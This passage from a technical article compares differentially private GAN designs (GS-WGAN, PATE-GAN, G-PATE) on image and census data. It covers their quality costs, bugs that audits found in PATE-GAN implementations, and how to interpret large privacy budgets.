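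Hiding an ordinary GAN's discriminator doesn't guarantee privacy, because nothing limits how much information about one record its gradients can pass to the generator. GS-WGAN does provide a guarantee, but it doesn't cover the hidden discriminators, so they have to stay secret. Chen and colleagues also describe a version for data held on many people's devices. Each device keeps its own discriminator and adds the noise before sending anything, so users don't have to trust the central server.

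### Designs based on voting

Two other designs hide their discriminators but use their votes. In *PATE-GAN*, by Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar (2019), the hidden discriminators are called teachers, and each trains on a separate part of the data. The teachers vote on whether each synthetic record looks real, and the developer adds noise to the vote count. Another discriminator, the student, learns from the synthetic records and the noisy votes, and the generator trains against the student. Each real record is used to train only one teacher, so it can change only one vote.

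Long, Lin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Scalable Differentially Private Generative Student Model via PATE* that a student that never sees real data may be a poor guide for the generator. In their design, G-PATE, the teachers vote on how to change each synthetic record, and there is no student. To reduce the privacy loss, the developer compresses the proposed changes into fewer numbers, then sorts each number into bins so that the teachers can vote for a bin.

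| Design | Networks trained on real data | Where the noise goes | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD on the discriminator | One discriminator, with noise | The discriminator's updates | Discriminator and generator |
| PATE-GAN | Teachers, without noise | Votes on whether a record looks real | Student and generator |
| G-PATE | Teachers, without noise | Votes on how to change a record | Generator |
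| GS-WGAN | Discriminators, without noise | Gradients passed to the generator | Generator |

G-PATE's formal definition of a private generator covers each synthetic record separately, which would be a weak guarantee for a large dataset. But its argument supports a stronger guarantee that covers the whole generator and everything it produces, because only noisy votes reach the generator and post-processing preserves their differential privacy.

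Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, note that the LOGAN attack doesn't apply to PATE-GAN, because an attacker can query the student but not the teachers. They also compared each teacher's loss on its own training records with other teachers' loss on the same records. In the two implementations that split the data correctly, the teacher's own loss was lower at first, but the two losses later converged. So PATE-GAN allows its teachers to overfit, but they don't always do so.

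Overfitting could still force the developer to stop training earlier. PATE-GAN's calculation adds less to ε when the teachers agree, and teachers that have memorised different records would probably agree less often, so training would reach the chosen ε sooner. Publishing the exact value of ε can also reveal something about the records, because that value depends on the data.

### What the guarantee costs in quality

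The table shows results for images. Where a privacy guarantee applies, δ = 0.00001. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, and lower is better. Accuracy is for a classifier trained on synthetic images and tested on real ones.

| Model | ε | MNIST: FID | MNIST: accuracy | Fashion-MNIST: FID | Fashion-MNIST: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | none | 3.4 | 97.0% | 16.5 | 79.5% |
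| DP-SGD, Bie and colleagues | 9.32 | 12.8 | 95.1% | 62.3 | 74.7% |
| GS-WGAN | 10 | 61.3 | 80% | 131.3 | 65% |
| G-PATE | 10 | 177.2 | 51% | 205.8 | 50% |
| DP-SGD, earlier version | 10 | 179.2 | 63% | 243.8 | 46% |

In 2020, GS-WGAN seemed to show that hiding the discriminator was better than the older method of adding noise to its training. Bie and colleagues then found that the older method had mostly suffered from poor training. The noise slows the discriminator's learning but not the generator's, so the generator gets too far ahead. They let the discriminator take 50 steps for each generator step instead of one. On MNIST at ε = 10, this change alone cut the FID from 205 to 18.5 and raised classifier accuracy from 40% to 93%. It did not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the number of noisy steps on real data stayed the same.

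The rows come from different papers with different networks, so small differences mean little, but the difference between 12.8 and 61.3 is large. A developer can keep an overfitted discriminator and still have a guarantee, but on this evidence doing so does not improve image quality. Privacy also reduces quality more on harder images. On celebrity faces, Bie and colleagues' FID rose from 30 without privacy to 171 with it, and accuracy at predicting gender fell from 92% to 82%. They acknowledge that diffusion models, another kind of image generator, gave better private images than their GANs.

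Tables of personal data can be easier to generate with a privacy guarantee. Frigerio and colleagues generated census records and trained a classifier on them to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The classifier was right 76.7% of the time when trained on records from an ordinary GAN, 75.3% with a private GAN at ε = 3 and 76.0% at ε = 7, compared with 77.2% for real records. For the private GANs, they gradually lowered the limit on each record's influence during training, which also reduced the noise.

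PATE-GAN's published results are harder to trust. Ganev and colleagues tested six public implementations, three of them by some of the original authors, on four datasets at a stated ε of 1. None matched the published performance. Counting only performance above guessing, they fell short by 25% to 77% on average. The original code came within about 3% of the published performance when Ganev and colleagues let it copy the exact label counts from the training data. But the privacy calculation doesn't account for that copying, so some of the published performance may have come from an unprotected use of the data.

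### Auditing the guarantee

A proof covers an algorithm, and a developer runs code. An audit checks the code by attacking it:

1. Choose a target record. Train the model many times with the target in the data and many times without it.
2. Have an attacker guess, from each run's output, whether the target was there.
3. Calculate the highest false-positive rate α and false-negative rate β that are consistent with the results at 95% confidence.
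4. Convert these into the smallest ε that could explain the attacker's success:

ε ≥ max{ ln((1 − α − δ)/β), ln((1 − β − δ)/α), 0 }

If this exceeds the stated ε, the guarantee is false. An audit can't prove a guarantee true, since a better attacker might do better.

Ganev and colleagues audited all six PATE-GAN implementations at a stated ε of 1, training 24,000 models. Their attackers saw only synthetic data. In one test, the dataset was four copies of the record (0, 0, 0), and the target was (1, 1, 1). In the other, the target was a real patient's record, chosen from a set of 858 cervical cancer records because it was easy to expose. All six implementations leaked well over the stated ε in both tests.

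Reading the code revealed 19 privacy violations. Two implementations had no teachers, only a single discriminator that saw all the data. In another, every teacher saw every record, so one person could influence all the votes. One program used Python's symbol for a different operation instead of the one for powers, so it calculated the wrong amount of noise. Four implementations took the range of each column directly from the data. In the test with (1, 1, 1), that range alone could reveal the target, however much noise the votes contained. Ganev and colleagues reported the problems in June 2024, and nobody had fixed any of them by February 2025.

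These errors don't refute the idea of hiding the discriminators, since most of them let information about the training data bypass the noise. But the two implementations that split the data correctly also leaked too much, even though a bug made them overestimate their privacy loss. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the fault may lie in PATE-GAN's analysis. It defines the noise differently from the analysis of PATE, the method PATE-GAN builds on, and omits a condition that one of PATE's theorems requires. PATE-GAN's guarantee is therefore in doubt until someone resolves these differences. GS-WGAN adds noise in another way and has a separate proof.

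### Is a guarantee with a large ε worth anything?

The images in the table above have an ε of about 10, at which an attacker could in theory have an advantage of 0.9999. GS-WGAN's test on data spread across many devices had an ε of 599. A critic could fairly say that such a large ε guarantees nothing, and that if attacks fail anyway, something else must be protecting people.

Attacks often fail. When Frigerio and colleagues attacked their census GAN through its discriminator, the attack's accuracy stayed close to 50% with enough noise, even on a small dataset where they considered ε large. Aerni and colleagues' classifier had an ε above 10⁸, but it also resisted attacks better than other defences of similar accuracy.

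One reason is that the bound allows for an attacker who knows every other training record, and the usual way of adding up the privacy loss also allows for one who sees every noisy update. A real attacker may see only a few thousand synthetic records. Sablayrolles and colleagues describe a range of weaker guarantees that would be enough against attackers who know less. They also note that there is no consensus on what makes a good ε. By their bound, an ε of 0.01, a thousandth of the value used for these images, would be enough to protect membership.

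A large ε doesn't show that a model leaks. But when ε is large, the evidence of safety comes from failed attacks, and is only as good as those attacks. Frigerio and colleagues report average results for an attack on the discriminator's scores. The average could hide a few exposed people, and the attack could miss a leak that reference models would reveal. Chen and colleagues judged GS-WGAN's privacy by ε alone and didn't attack it. At ε = 10, the formal guarantee still holds however much the hidden discriminators overfit, but it is too weak to rule out a generator that reveals nearly every member.

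Audits are also much less useful at this level. Ganev and colleagues tested their attackers on 400 models trained with the target and 400 without. Even if an attacker made no mistakes, the true error rates could be as high as 0.9%, so the audit could never show an ε above about 4.7. A program with a stated ε of 10 would pass however badly it leaked. To show an ε of 10, an auditor would need about 80,000 models of each kind and an attacker who was right about all of them. With less computation, a developer can audit the same code at ε = 1, where serious bugs show up, before using it at 10. That tests whether the noise works as intended, but the developer would still have to attack the final generator to find out how much it leaks.
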